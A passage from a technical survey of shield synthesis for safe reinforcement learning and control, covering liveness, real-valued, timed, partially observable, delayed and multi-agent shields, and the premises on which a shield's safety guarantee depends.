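Other actions keep their values. The shield then sets negative values to 0 and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Finally, it removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold θ and rescales again. The number γ controls how strongly the shield enforces the rule, and an operator can change it while the system runs.

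Suppose the robot's policy stays with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, and θ is 0.05. After c stays in a row, the shield lowers the probability of staying to 0.9/(1 + γc). Once this is 0.05 or less, the robot has to go.

| γ | Average number of stays before going | Most stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9 | no limit |
| 0.001 | about 8 | 17,000 |
| 0.1 | about 3 | 170 |
| 1 | about 1.5 | 17 |

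The shield therefore imposes a deadline here, but the deadline depends on γ, θ and the policy's probabilities. A designer who needs the robot to reach its charger within 200 steps should write that limit into the specification.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy always follows the template, so it satisfies the specification from every state in the winning region. The designer can compute the template from a game in which the environment is an opponent, which guarantees that every run satisfies the specification, or from a game with random moves, which guarantees that the specification holds with probability 1. The second option can handle the charger behind the unreliable door, where no deadline is realizable.

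Minimal interference is harder to define for liveness than for safety. Anand and colleagues prove that the designer can make interference as small as desired in two respects. For any fixed number of steps, a small enough γ and θ make every beginning of a run that can still satisfy the specification almost as likely as it was without the shield. For a Büchi objective, the loss in average reward can also be made arbitrarily small if all states are in the winning region and the agent can get from any state to any other. The loss shrinks because a small γ makes detours rare, so a designer who wants frequent visits to the Büchi states has to accept a larger loss in reward.

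Under the same conditions, the guarantee adds little to what an unshielded policy achieves. Anand and colleagues point out that any policy giving every action positive probability will visit the required region infinitely often anyway, with probability 1. In practice, these visits may be extremely rare. The guarantee matters more where some moves are irreversible or an opponent can block access to the region.

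The experiments therefore measured how often the visits occurred. Anand and colleagues generated 383 grids with 5 to 13 cells per side and random walls, and trained a robot on each to maximize its average reward. They then required it to keep visiting a particular region and ran it for 100,000 steps. For comparison, they made the robot's policy more random without guiding it anywhere. When the two earned similar rewards, the shielded robot visited the region much more often. Raising γ increased visits and reduced reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the region was far from the high-reward cells.

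Anand and colleagues also applied the shield to Lunar Lander, a standard simulated landing task. The policy had learned to land safely but not necessarily on the landing pad, and the shield had to make the lander touch down there. They published recordings of this test but no success rates. They also could not compare their method with the most similar earlier shields because the software was not accessible.

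### Real-valued signals

The shields for finished systems in earlier sections read and write Boolean signals, but a controller for an engine or a vehicle outputs numbers. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from rules in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which applies temporal operators to real-valued signals and attaches time intervals to the operators. For example, F[0,90] p means that p holds at some moment in the next 90 time units, and G[0,90] p means that p holds throughout those 90 units.

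One of their examples is an engine controller that outputs μ, the relative error in the mix of air and fuel. In power mode, |μ| must stay below 0.2. After a switch from power mode to normal mode, it must settle below 0.02. An ordinary shield that treats "|μ| < 0.2" and "|μ| < 0.02" as two Boolean signals can output a combination that no value of μ satisfies. If μ is 0.3 when the stricter limit applies, both signals are false, and a shield that changes as few signals as possible will make only the second one true. |μ| would then have to be below 0.02 but not below 0.2.

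Before synthesis, Wu and colleagues use a solver for linear constraints to find combinations of conditions that are impossible. Checking the conditions only in pairs would miss some of these. For example, any two of the conditions x + y ≤ 1.53, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 are compatible, but all three together are not. Wu and colleagues then add two automata to the safety game, one that forbids the shield to output an impossible combination and another that marks combinations the system can never produce, so that the shield does not have to handle them.

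While the system runs, the Boolean shield determines which conditions must hold, and a second component finds numbers that satisfy them. Any number between −0.2 and 0.2 might satisfy the rule for power mode, but jumping from one end of this range to the other could disturb the rest of the engine. The component therefore tries to keep each value close to the recent average. It first extrapolates from the last few values and calls the solver only if the result breaks a condition.

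Synthesizing a single shield for five engine rules took 1.15 seconds, and the shield had 158 states. In all seven applications that Wu and colleagues tried, a correction took less than half a millisecond. In one simulation, they gave a car a faulty command to accelerate when it was supposed to wait for another car at a junction. The shield kept it stationary, which prevented a collision.

The method requires linear conditions, and the shield checks the signals only once per time step, so it can miss a violation between steps. In the engine example, Wu and colleagues note that the shield does not repair the flawed system, which includes the engine itself. The shield corrects the value of μ that other components receive, but the actual mixture may still be wrong.

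### Formulas about numbers

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez et al., 2025) extends shielding to LTL formulas whose basic statements can come from a mathematical theory, such as arithmetic on integers or real numbers. It builds on an earlier method that replaces these statements with Boolean variables and adds a constraint that specifies which combinations the system can achieve for each possible input. Ordinary synthesis can then solve the Boolean problem, and a solver supplies the actual values at run time.

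A pump illustrates why the theory matters. After a low reading, it must deliver more than 3 litres per second but less than a limit the operator sets, which is never below 4. If the limit is 4, a pump with a continuous dial can deliver 3.5 litres per second, but one with only whole-number settings has no legal output. The same formula is therefore realizable over the real numbers but not over the integers, although its Boolean statements are identical in both cases.

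Whether an algorithm can always find a shield depends on what the formulas can express. The translation to Boolean variables works if the theory is decidable for the queries the algorithm makes and each statement concerns the values at a single step. If formulas can also relate a value to its successor, as in "the next x is x + 1", the problem becomes undecidable in general. Such formulas can describe the run of any computer program using two integer variables that can be increased, decreased and compared with zero. An algorithm that always determined whether a shield exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

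### Clocks

*Timed automata* avoid the same difficulty with time, which also changes from step to step, by restricting how they use clocks. All clocks run at the same speed, and the automaton can only reset a clock to zero or compare it with a whole number. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) synthesize shields from safety rules written as timed automata.

Suppose a controller must lower the barrier at a railway crossing within 12 seconds after a sensor detects a train. The automaton sets a clock to zero when the train is detected and enters its error state if the clock passes 12 while the barrier is still up. The controller may lower the barrier at any time within that limit, such as after 3.2 or 11.9 seconds. If it has not done so by 12 seconds, the shield must lower the barrier itself. A shield that only checked the controller's commands would miss this violation,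 because the controller can break the rule without issuing a command.

The clock has infinitely many possible values, but the game has to distinguish only finitely many cases. With a single clock and whole-number limits up to 12, 3.2 and 3.7 seconds are equivalent. The clock can be at one of the 13 whole numbers from 0 to 12, in one of the 12 gaps between them, or above 12, which makes 26 cases. A second clock with the same limit raises the standard upper bound to 5,408, because the order in which the two clocks reach their next whole numbers also matters. Tools usually group these cases into larger sets, such as "the clock is at most 12", so they need not list a state for every second of a deadline.

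Bloem, Jensen and colleagues construct pre-shields and post-shields. They extend the post-shield so that it returns control to the system within a guaranteed time, the timed counterpart of k-stabilization. They tested timed post-shields on a learning agent that controlled a platoon of cars. The exact method does not work for models with richer dynamics. If clocks can pause, or if a quantity such as a water level changes at different speeds in different modes, whether a shield exists is again undecidable in general.

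### Timed tasks with barrier functions

Control barrier functions avoid the game entirely, but in their basic form they only keep a system inside a fixed set. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, extend them to tasks with deadlines in STL. In their first test, a learning robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps:

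G[0,210] F[0,90] (Charger₁ ∨ Charger₂)

The barrier function measures how much time the robot has to spare. Let τ be the time left, D the distance to the charger, c the charger's top speed, v the robot's top speed and w the strongest disturbance, such as wind. Then

b = τ − (D + cτ)/(v − w).

The fraction is the time the robot needs if the charger moves away at full speed and the wind always blows against the robot. Suppose the charger is 30 metres away and 40 steps remain. The robot can move 1.2 metres per step, the wind can slow it by 0.2, and the charger can move 0.2. The robot may need 38 steps, so it has 2 to spare. If the robot and the charger both stay still, b falls to 0 after two and a half steps.

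At each step, the safeguard makes the smallest change to the robot's chosen velocity that keeps b from falling too fast. When there are several tasks, it first finds an order in which the robot can complete them all, then enforces whichever deadline is tightest. It requires only the chargers' current positions, current velocities and top speeds, not their future movements.

The robot met its charging rule 99.56 percent of the time during training. In a harder test, it had to visit two randomly moving targets within set times, remain at each for 10 steps, and visit a charger every 110 steps. It succeeded 95.2 percent of the time. In both tests, the robot earned less reward than one without these requirements because it had to leave the place where it earned reward.

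Most failures were late arrivals. When the robot cannot move fast enough to satisfy the barrier condition, the method relaxes the condition by an amount ε so that the robot still has a permitted velocity. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the delay is then at most ε/γ steps, where γ here is the constant that controls how fast b may fall. But the optimization sets ε while the robot is moving, so this bound does not tell the designer the maximum delay in advance.

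The time intervals in these tasks are all finite, so the rules are deadlines rather than true liveness properties. The formula for b assumes that the robot can move in any direction immediately. A car that has to turn first needs more time. Yüksel and colleagues leave a full analysis of such dynamics to later work.

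## Shielding large, hidden, delayed or shared environments

Most of the shields described so far control a single agent and use a model that is small enough to solve and whose current state is always known. These conditions often fail in practice. A designer can usually still build a shield, but with a narrower guarantee or tighter restrictions.

### Leaving out what safety does not need

Every variable in a model multiplies the number of states. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, model a car approaching a junction with 51 possible distances (0 to 100 metres in steps of 2) and 21 possible speeds (0 to 20 metres per second). Adding more cars, and then a fuel gauge with 100 levels, would give these totals:

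| Model | States |
|---|---|
| One car | 51 × 21 = 1,071 |
| Two cars | about 1.15 million |
| Three cars | about 1.23 billion |
| Three cars and one fuel gauge | about 123 billion |

A designer can drop a variable without loss if the safety rules do not mention it and it does not affect how the other variables change. The fuel gauge meets these conditions if the car brakes equally well with a full or an empty tank. Jansen and colleagues could leave out the dots in Pac-Man because they also met these conditions.

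Whether the road is wet matters to the shield because a wet road lengthens the braking distance. The designer can keep this variable, which doubles the number of states, or drop it and assume the road is always wet. The smaller model is still conservative, but its shield brakes earlier than necessary on dry roads.

### Computing risks only for the next decision

Dropping variables doesn't help much when the positions of many moving objects all matter. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, therefore compute the shield while the agent runs, and only for decisions that are about to arise. One of their examples is a robot that inspects machines in a factory where the corridors are too narrow for two robots to pass. The robot chooses a direction only at crossings, so the shield can use the time the robot spends in a corridor to prepare for the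 next one:

1. When the robot enters a corridor, the shield works out where the other robots could be when it reaches the next crossing, and with what probability.
2. It extends this model by a further h steps, in which all the robots may make new choices.
3. It computes the risk of each corridor that leaves the crossing, with risk defined as for other probabilistic shields.
4. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky compared with the safest one.

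The initial risk estimate averages over the possible movements of other agents. Suppose another robot is equally likely to turn into the left or right corridor, and meeting it there means a collision. Each corridor then has a risk of 50 percent. Once the other robot turns left, the risk becomes 100 percent in the left corridor and 0 in the right. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes how to reuse earlier calculations to update the estimates after each such choice, if enough time remains.

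Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 shield computations for each setting in the game with two competing snakes. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and at close to 30 steps the average was more than 10 seconds. Longer snakes made little difference to the time, although the number of ways a snake can lie on the map grows exponentially with its length. By comparison, Jansen and colleagues' shield for the largest Pac-Man maze, with a horizon of only 10 steps, took hours to compute in advance.

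With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent never lost a game to a collision during training. It then won 96 of 100 games with its shield on, while an agent trained without a shield won 54.

Online shielding weakens the usual guarantee by covering only the chosen horizon, so the agent can still reach a state where every option is dangerous. It also cannot guarantee a result before the next decision, because the computation has no fixed time limit. The method therefore suits agents that can wait safely, such as a robot that can stop in its corridor, but would not suit the car at the cliff, which cannot pause.

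### Searching a few steps ahead in a simulator

Sometimes nobody can write a usable model, but an exact simulator exists. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) studied this case with Atari 2600 games in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games, such as "don't lose a life" or "don't walk out of bounds", and tested six trained agents. All six agents violated 24 properties. Only four properties held for every agent, and these were so easy that an agent acting at random satisfied them more than half the time.

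The full version of *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* describes a shield that tries out actions in the simulator before the agent takes them. It first simulates the next few steps of the agent's own policy. If this leads to a violation, the shield goes back and tries other actions until it finds a safe path. With 18 actions per step, there are about 1.9 million paths of 5 steps and 3.6 trillion paths of 10. The shield rarely has to search them all, because the agent's own path is usually safe.

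With this shield, all the agents satisfied all the *shallow* properties, those whose violations could have been prevented by changing an action at most 10 frames earlier. In the game Assault, for example, an agent can avoid overheating its gun if it stops firing just before the limit. The shield did much less for other properties. Of the 43 properties in the full version, one agent still violated 26 in every test game with a look-ahead of 5 steps. In Bowling, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss.

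A longer search would catch more violations but could still miss later ones. Suppose the car is at distance 9 from the cliff with speed 4, and its controller selects the action that holds that speed. The car would move to distance 5 and could then brake to reach distance 2, so a two-step search finds a safe path. But the next braking step covers 2 cells and takes the car over the edge. A three-step search would prevent this accident, but a faster car would need a longer search.

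A predictive safety filter requires its paths to end in a set known to be safe. The Atari shield does not, so a safe path of 5 steps can end where no safe sixth step exists. When the shield finds no safe path, it lets the agent follow its original policy.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the exact emulator with a model that the agent learns from experience, and uses learned estimates of future penalties to account for what happens after the simulated path ends. The theory gives only a probabilistic bound on how accurately the shield predicts violations.

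### When the agent cannot see the whole state

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state, and several states may fit the same observation. A shield can track the *belief support*, which is the set of all states that fit the observations and actions so far. Since the agent might be in any of these states, the shield may allow an action only if it is safe in all of them.

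Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a row, and the floor ends after cell 5. The action "forward" moves it one or two cells, and the robot cannot tell which. It can also stay still, or scan its surroundings to find out which cell it is in.

| Latest action | Possible cells | Is "forward" safe next? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes |
| Forward | 2, 3 | Yes |
| Forward | 3, 4, 5 | No, the robot could fall from 4 and would fall from 5 |
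| Scan, which shows cell 3 | 3 | Yes |

Before the scan, the shield blocks "forward" even though the robot is in cell 3, where moving would be harmless. The scan rules out the possibilities in which moving would be unsafe, without changing the robot's position.

The shield needs a single action that is safe in every state the robot might be in, not just a safe action for each state. Suppose a conveyor belt carries the robot to a point where it must step off to the left or the right. There is a hole on one side, but the robot does not know which. Stepping to the side without the hole is safe, but neither step is safe in both cases. The shield must therefore keep the robot off the belt until the robot has found the hole.

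The shield thus has to solve a game on *sets* of states, and a model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, by Carr, Junges and colleagues, uses six grid tasks. The smallest has 37 states and so about 137 billion sets. The specifications require the agent to avoid bad states with certainty and reach a goal with probability 1. Finding a policy that does both is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

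Carr and colleagues avoid listing the sets by using a method from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which relies on a solver for Boolean formulas. The method searches for a large winning region, but not necessarily the largest, so the shield may forbid some safe actions. Computing the shields took between 2 seconds for the task with 37 states and 167 seconds for one with 5,976.

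As in a safety game, the shield does not need the transition probabilities. A conservative model is enough if the specification only forbids bad states, but if the agent has to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible in reality. Suppose the model contains a door that sometimes opens, so the shield lets the robot wait there. If the real door never opens, the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal. The agent must also keep trying every allowed action, and the guarantee sets no limit on how long the agent takes to reach the goal.

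Over 5,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents violated the specification in 3,153 episodes on average, and the shielded agents violated it in none. Switching the shield off abruptly during training led to 1,867 violations, and phasing it out gradually led to 27.

Carr and colleagues also tried giving agents the set of possible states without a shield. This often helped the agents learn faster, but they still had to take unsafe actions to find out that those actions were unsafe. In the task with 37 states, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 with one.

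In one task, a rover with uncertain movements had to reach a goal without running out of fuel. The shield made it turn back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out, so it sometimes needed several attempts. An unshielded rover that took the risk could do better in very short episodes, but this advantage faded in longer ones.

For larger problems, *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) introduces an algorithm that computes winning regions in factored form. The paper uses these regions to shield a planner that chooses actions at run time.

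### When observations arrive late

When observations arrive δ steps late, the shield also has to work with a set of possible states. It has the state from δ steps ago and the agent's actions since then, but not the environment's. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the set of states that could have resulted the *forward set*.

At the junction, the other car can speed up or slow down by up to 2 metres per second every second. Suppose the shield last observed it driving at 10 metres per second. After t seconds, the car has travelled between 10t − t² and 10t + t² metres. This range is 0.5 metres wide after a delay of half a second, 2 metres after one second, and 4.5 metres after one and a half seconds. The shield has to prevent a collision for every position in the range.

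The shield also has to remember the agent's last δ actions, because they affect where the agent is now. With three possible actions and a delay of three steps, there are 27 action sequences for each of the 1.15 million states, or about 31 million cases. To keep the game manageable, the algorithm solves it first without delay, then with a delay of one step, and so on. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard it before the next round.

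Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. One shield protected a car at the junction, and another protected pedestrians at a crossing. They also used a grid world where a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. The grid-world figures are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay in steps | Synthesis time, junction | Synthesis time, pedestrians | Treasures collected | Interventions |
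|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given | 0.8 s | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 13 s | 9 s | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 48 s | 34 s | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 167 s | 119 s | 26.8 | 122.0 |

After the first step of delay, each additional step made synthesis about three and a half times slower. The robot also collected 37 percent fewer treasures with a three-step delay than with none, because the shield kept it farther from the child's last observed position.

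In the CARLA driving simulator, a deliberately reckless driver with a shield had no collisions at the junction in any of the scenarios tested. The shields for longer delays braked earlier and often switched on and off, because the worst case they were built for usually did not happen. In the pedestrian test, rounding errors in the model sometimes left the shield with no allowed action, but this led to no violations.

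When one of these shields has to replace an action, the current state is unknown, so the shield picks the action with the best average result over the forward set, for example the one that leaves the agent the most steps away from an unsafe state. It picks only from actions that are safe in every state in the set, so the choice affects only how often the shield will intervene later.

The guarantee holds for delays of up to δ steps. The designer therefore needs a reliable upper limit on the delay, but setting this limit too high makes the agent more cautious all the time.

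### When several agents share a space

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two agents, blue and orange, on a row of six cells. At each step, each agent moves left, moves right or stays. The agents must never enter the same cell or swap places.

Suppose a blue agent is on the left, an orange agent is on the right, and there is one empty cell between them. Either agent can safely move into the cell if the other stays, but they collide if both move. Two separate shields, each designed on the assumption that the other agent stays, would allow both moves and therefore the collision.

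Assuming that the other agent might do anything also fails, because orange could then drive blue to the end of the row and run into it there. Blue's winning region would be empty, even though both agents could stay safe by not moving.

#### One central shield

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' first solution is a single shield that checks the *joint action*, the combination of all the agents' choices. With one empty cell between the agents, it allows eight of the nine combinations. When it corrects a combination, it changes as few agents' actions as possible. For example, if the agents are next to each other and orange tries to move into blue's cell while blue stays, the shield makes orange stay too and gives orange a penalty.

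The shield in this example tracks only the distance between the agents, which can take 11 values, instead of all 36 pairs of positions. But the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a grid of 100 cells with five actions per agent, two agents have 10,000 combinations of positions and 25 joint actions, while four agents have 100 million and 625.

#### Factored shields

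Their second solution divides the environment among several shields, each covering only some of the states. Agents leave one shield and join another as they cross a border. If the 100 cells were split into four areas of 25, and each shield handled at most two agents, each would have to distinguish about 26² = 676 cases (25 cells, or outside the area, for each agent). The four shields together would have about 2,700 cases instead of 100 million. But a third agent would have to wait outside an area that already contained two, even if it could enter safely.

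ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both solutions on six problems in grid worlds and a navigation task, with two learning algorithms. They report that both kept the agents safe during training without making the learned policies worse, and that factored shields could handle more agents. The convergence argument for a single shielded learner does not carry over to several agents, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the other agents learn.

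Agents under a factored shield still have to communicate. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes *dynamic shields* as an extension that reduces this communication by giving each agent its own shield and merging the shields of agents that come close to each other.

#### Local shields with a contract

The same 2024 paper applies *assume-guarantee reasoning* to shielding. Each agent has a local shield that enforces a guarantee about that agent's behavior and may assume that the other agents' guarantees hold. In the row of cells, blue's guarantee could be that it never moves right when orange is one or two cells away. Orange's could be that it never moves left when blue is in the next cell. Each agent can then always stay where it is, and no combination of allowed actions leads to a collision.

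*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes these promises as safety formulas φ₁, …, φₙ, one for each agent. Agent i must satisfy φᵢ and may assume all the other formulas. For safety properties, this circular reliance of blue on orange and orange on blue can work because the promises apply step by step. If each agent can keep its promise at the next step whenever the others have kept theirs so far, no agent can be the first to break the contract.

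The same reasoning can fail for liveness. Suppose two robots are each guaranteed to leave a room eventually if the other does. If both stay forever, both guarantees hold, but the room never empties.

Local shields also restrict agents more than a central shield does. Each shield has no information about the other agent's choice at the same step, so every combination of locally allowed actions must be safe. With one empty cell between blue and orange, the local shields must block one of them from entering it, which leaves six combinations, compared with eight under the central shield. When the agents are next to each other, six combinations are safe, but local shields can allow at most four of them. No single pair of local shields is the most permissive, because letting blue use the gap is as permissive as letting orange use it.

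In return, the shields can be much smaller. With ten agents on a row of 100 cells, a central shield that tracked every position would have to handle up to 10²⁰ combinations. If each agent followed the same kind of contract with its neighbours, its shield would only need to track the distances to the agents on its left and right, which have at most 10,000 combinations.

The guarantee now depends on every agent following the contract. If orange's shield fails, or if a person who never agreed to the contract takes over orange, blue may be hit even if its own shield works correctly. A designer who cannot control an agent should therefore treat it as part of the environment, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues do with the other car at the junction.

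## Checking where the guarantee ends

The correctness proof for a shield establishes a conditional statement. The shielded system never violates its specification, provided that:

1. the formula forbids the harm that the designer wants to prevent,
2. the environment model allows everything the real environment does,
3. the labels that reach the shield, such as the water level, are correct,
4. the action that the shield permits or substitutes is the one that actually happens,
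5. the system starts in the winning region, and
6. the running code makes the same decisions as the synthesized strategy.

The proof assumes all six premises, so someone has to check them by other means. A probabilistic shield needs the same premises but gives a weaker guarantee, because limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run.

### A tank that fills too fast

The water-tank shield assumes that at most 2 litres flow in per second. Suppose the water pressure rises and the real inflow becomes 3 litres. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the valve is then supposed to stay open for three seconds. If nothing flows out, the tank overflows:

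| Seconds after opening | Highest level in the model | Real level | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 93 | Allows opening |
| 1 | 95 | 96 | Detects a mismatch and allows everything |
| 2 | 97 | 99 | Allows everything |
| 3 | 99 | 102 (overflow) | Allows everything |

After one second, the level has risen by more than the model permits. The game enters the paradise state, where no action can lose the game, so the shield forbids none. Closing the valve at 96 litres would break the three-second rule but prevent an overflow, and the shield neither requires nor forbids it.

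The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues rules out violations only while the model holds. The model failed before the overflow, so the overflow does not refute the proof.

Paradise has no exit, so a single one-second surge disables this shield permanently, even if the inflow then returns to normal. A designer should make the code raise an alarm on entering paradise and switch to a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues call for a fallback whenever a system leaves the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the safest action available. For this fault, the fallback could close the valve and accept the wear. The code could restart the shield once the tank is back in the winning region and somebody has corrected the model.

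In this case the alarm comes two seconds before the overflow. If the level jumped from 93 to 101 litres in one second, the alarm and the overflow would happen at the same time. The fault can also stay hidden for a long time, because while 1 litre flows out every second, an inflow of 3 litres raises the level by only 2, which the model allows. The fault does no harm until the outflow stops.

Before deployment, the designer can replay recordings of the real tank through the model. A single rejected step proves that the model is not conservative. If the model accepts all 86,400 steps in a full day's recording, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about three a day, at 95 percent confidence, and even that bound assumes that the steps are independent and that conditions stay the same. Testing the extremes is more informative, for instance by opening the valve at the highest possible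 water pressure with the outflow shut.

It also helps to calculate how much a more cautious assumption would lower the opening limit. If the inflow is at most q litres per second, the limit is 99 − 3q litres. Allowing for 3 litres per second instead of 2 lowers it from 93 to 90 litres, a small reduction in a 100-litre tank.

### Readings, valves, restarts and code

A shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision", but Könighofer and colleagues point out that it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Wrong labels can be harder to notice than a wrong model. If the tank's sensor reads 3 litres too low, then at a real level of 96 litres the shield receives 93 and allows the agent to open the valve. The readings then rise to 95, 97 and 99, which all fit the model, so no alarm goes off as the real level rises to 102.

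A sensor that is stuck at 50 litres would never trigger the alarm either. The model allows the level to stay in its band whether the valve is open or closed, so a constant reading never contradicts it. A model that allows more behaviour can reveal fewer faults. Designers therefore need separate checks, such as a second sensor of a different type, or an alarm for readings that have not changed for an implausibly long time. They can also feed the shield false readings during testing to see whether they are detected.

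The valve can also fail to carry out the shield's commands. If the valve has been open for a while and the level is in band 98, the shield orders it to close. If the valve jams, the level can pass 100 litres one second later. The model rules out a rising level with a closed valve, so the rise would reveal the fault, but too late to keep the level within the limit. A slow valve is easier to deal with. If it takes half a second to close, up to 1 more litre can flow in, so the opening limit should be 92 litres instead of 93. The designer can measure this delay, have the valve report its position, and check that no manual override or second controller can change the command before it reaches the valve.

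The starting state needs to be checked every time the shield starts, including after a power cut. Suppose the restarted shield can read the valve's setting but not how long the valve has held it. Keeping that setting for two more seconds is safe, whatever happened before, if the valve is closed and the level is in bands 3 to 98, or if the valve is open and the level is in bands 1 to 94. After those two seconds, the valve has held its setting for at least three seconds, so the exact state is known. At other levels, the state may already be outside the winning region, in which case the shield needs its fallback.

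The last premise is that the code matches the synthesized table. Suppose a programmer bases each decision on the reading from the previous second. If the valve has been open for a while and the old reading is in band 96, the code lets the valve stay open. But the level may already be in band 98, and another second can make the tank overflow. A small shield can be tested completely. The tank has 600 ordinary states and two actions, so a program can compare all 1,200 decisions with the table.

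A second program can check the table without repeating the synthesis. It confirms that every state in the winning region has an allowed action, that no allowed action can lead out of the region, and that the region does not contain the error state. This takes one pass over the game's transitions. The check would catch a synthesis error that made the shield unsafe, but not one that made it too strict.

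### A formula that permits the harm

Even if the other five premises hold, the formula may not express what its author meant. The rule that the tank's valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds is meant to limit wear. Suppose the heater uses the least energy at one water level, and the agent learns to hold the water there by switching the valve as often as the rule allows. It switches every three seconds, or 28,800 times a day. The agent would satisfy the formula, but a valve built for a million switches would wear out in about five weeks.

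The shield would not raise an alarm, because the specification automaton visits only its ordinary states. Proving the shield correct again would not help either, because the mistake is in translating "limit the wear" into "wait three seconds", a step that no proof covers.

A longer minimum time between switches would reduce wear, but it would also restrict when the agent can operate the valve. With 30 seconds, the valve would switch at most 2,880 times a day and last almost a year, but the agent could open it only at 39 litres or less and close it only at 31 litres or more. With 50 seconds, as shown earlier, no shield exists. Limiting the number of switches per day would address the wear directly, though the specification automaton would then have to count both switches and time.

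To find such errors, the designer can collect examples of acceptable and harmful traces before writing the formula, then check which ones the automaton rejects. A more demanding test is to train an agent to cause the harm. If an agent rewarded for every switch can ruin the valve despite the shield, the formula is incomplete. Once the system is running, its operators should also measure the harm itself, not just count rule violations.

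One experiment in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* distinguishes these two measures. In a racing game, the harm was the car leaving the road and continuing to spin. The shield's rule forbade the car to stay off the road for several steps in a row, which often comes before a spin. The experiment counted the spins themselves, so it tested whether enforcing this rule helped prevent them.

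### Learning the model from experience

Three recent methods try to relax the second premise, that the designer already has a correct model. Dynamic shielding starts without a model. It records what the agent and the environment do during training, arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, and merges branches that seem to behave alike. This produces a finite-state machine, from which the method computes a shield. It repeats the process as new data arrive.

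Merging states lets the shield block actions that the agent has never tried in exactly the same situation. Early in training, however, there is little evidence against any merger, and a wrong one can make harmless actions look dangerous. The method therefore merges two states only if they share a long enough sequence.

The method treats an action as safe if nobody has yet observed its outcome, because the agent could not learn if such actions were blocked. In the tank example, a shield built this way could not learn to prevent overflows until at least one had happened. The learned machine contains only observed behavior and whatever the mergers add, whereas a conservative model allows for everything that might happen.

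The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit. The shield is safe if the learned machine covers all the behaviour of the real system. The paper argues that the machine eventually will if the agent explores every available action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. It gives no bound on the number of violations before then. The theory also assumes that the system is deterministic once the agent's and the environment's actions are fixed, and the shield must be able to observe the environment's actions, such as the actual inflow of water. The test tasks in the experiments had all other randomness removed.

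The experiments covered seven tasks, with 30 training runs for each method. Dynamic shielding led to the fewest harmful training episodes in every task. Compared with training without a shield, it reduced them by about 77 percent in the racing game, but only from an average of 6,996 to 5,623 in a grid world with a second robot that moved at random. In that grid world, the best controllers trained with dynamic shielding completed 73 percent of their test episodes safely, compared with 80 percent for controllers trained without a shield. The paper's explanation is that generalizing from earlier accidents probably also blocked some useful exploration.

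Dynamic shielding requires less knowledge from the designer, but accidents happen while it learns what is missing. Those accidents may be acceptable in a simulator, although the learned machine then describes the simulator. If even the first accident would be a disaster, learning this way defeats the purpose of a shield.

### Proving safety for a range of models

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from equations with unknown quantities in them. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. Let x be its position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time between two decisions. The train may accelerate only if

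x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for time T, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. An expert writes this rule and proves it safe in a logic for continuous motion, using a proof assistant where necessary. The shield then only has to evaluate the inequality, so it needs no table of states.

In a second version, the train does not respond exactly as commanded. A command u produces the acceleration θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield relies only on the braking rate that its bounds on θ and φ guarantee, which is (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

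Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.7 metres per second squared and the stopping distance is 286 metres. If later measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 for θ and 0.05 for φ, the rate rises to 0.9 and the distance falls to 222 metres. The shield becomes less strict as the train gathers data, and a single proof covers all these cases.

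Each new bound has a small chance of being wrong because the measurements are noisy. The shield adds up these chances and stops changing its bounds once the total reaches a fixed limit, for example one in a million for the whole run. Averaging n independent measurements reduces the margin for noise by a factor of √n. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and each bound may have a one in 100 million chance of being wrong, the margin is 0.56 for one measurement and 0.056 for a hundred.

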